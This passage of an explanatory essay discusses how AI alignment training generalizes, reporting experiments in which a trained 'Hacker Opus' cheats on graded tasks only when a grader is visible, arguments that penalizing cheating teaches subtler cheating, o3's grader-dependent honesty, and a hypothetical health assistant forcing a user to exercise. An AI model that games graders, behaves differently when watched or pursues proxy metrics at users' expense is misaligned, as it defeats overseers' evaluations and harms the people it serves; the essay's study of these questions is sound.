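The optimists' best argument applies emergent misalignment in reverse. If training on bad code can evoke a whole malicious character, a modest number of good examples might evoke the whole human idea of goodness, which the model already learned from text, without anyone having to write an example for every situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that many people had feared that training on good behavior would make a model behave well only in isolated cases and leave it otherwise misaligned.

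Kaplan's figures fit this hope, since models with larger pretraining did better on an automated measure of misalignment. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan warned that growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that a model's character can also differ between contexts after training for reward. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated widely on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did such things only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. Most of its character survived the training but did not control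 its behavior when it thought it was being graded.

This result counts against the hope that good examples spread everywhere, because the same boundary could confine good behavior. It also counts against the critics' simplest prediction, that training on flawed rewards corrupts a model throughout. The persona theory can describe the model as a person who is decent in daily life but treats every exam as a game. But the theory did not predict this result for Hacker Opus, and Anthropic's earlier cheating experiment made Claude misbehave much more broadly.

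Christiano (2026), who co-invented RLHF, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Højmark and colleagues explain why this could be hard to fix. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses the grader's criteria gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. Further alignment training may only teach it what this particular grader rewards.

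A model could also do harm without thinking about its grader. One reader of *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might force the user to exercise endlessly because it had come to value those numbers rather than the reward, so a test for reward-seeking would miss the problem.

The o3 results give some support to Steven Byrnes's warning that earlier experiments may no longer describe an AI that keeps learning. Researchers who tested only the early version would have badly underestimated how much the late version's honesty depended on the grader. But the results also support Nora Belrose's reply that developers can study such learning as it happens. Højmark and colleagues found the change by testing successive versions, which they could do only because OpenAI took part in the research and supplied those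 versions.
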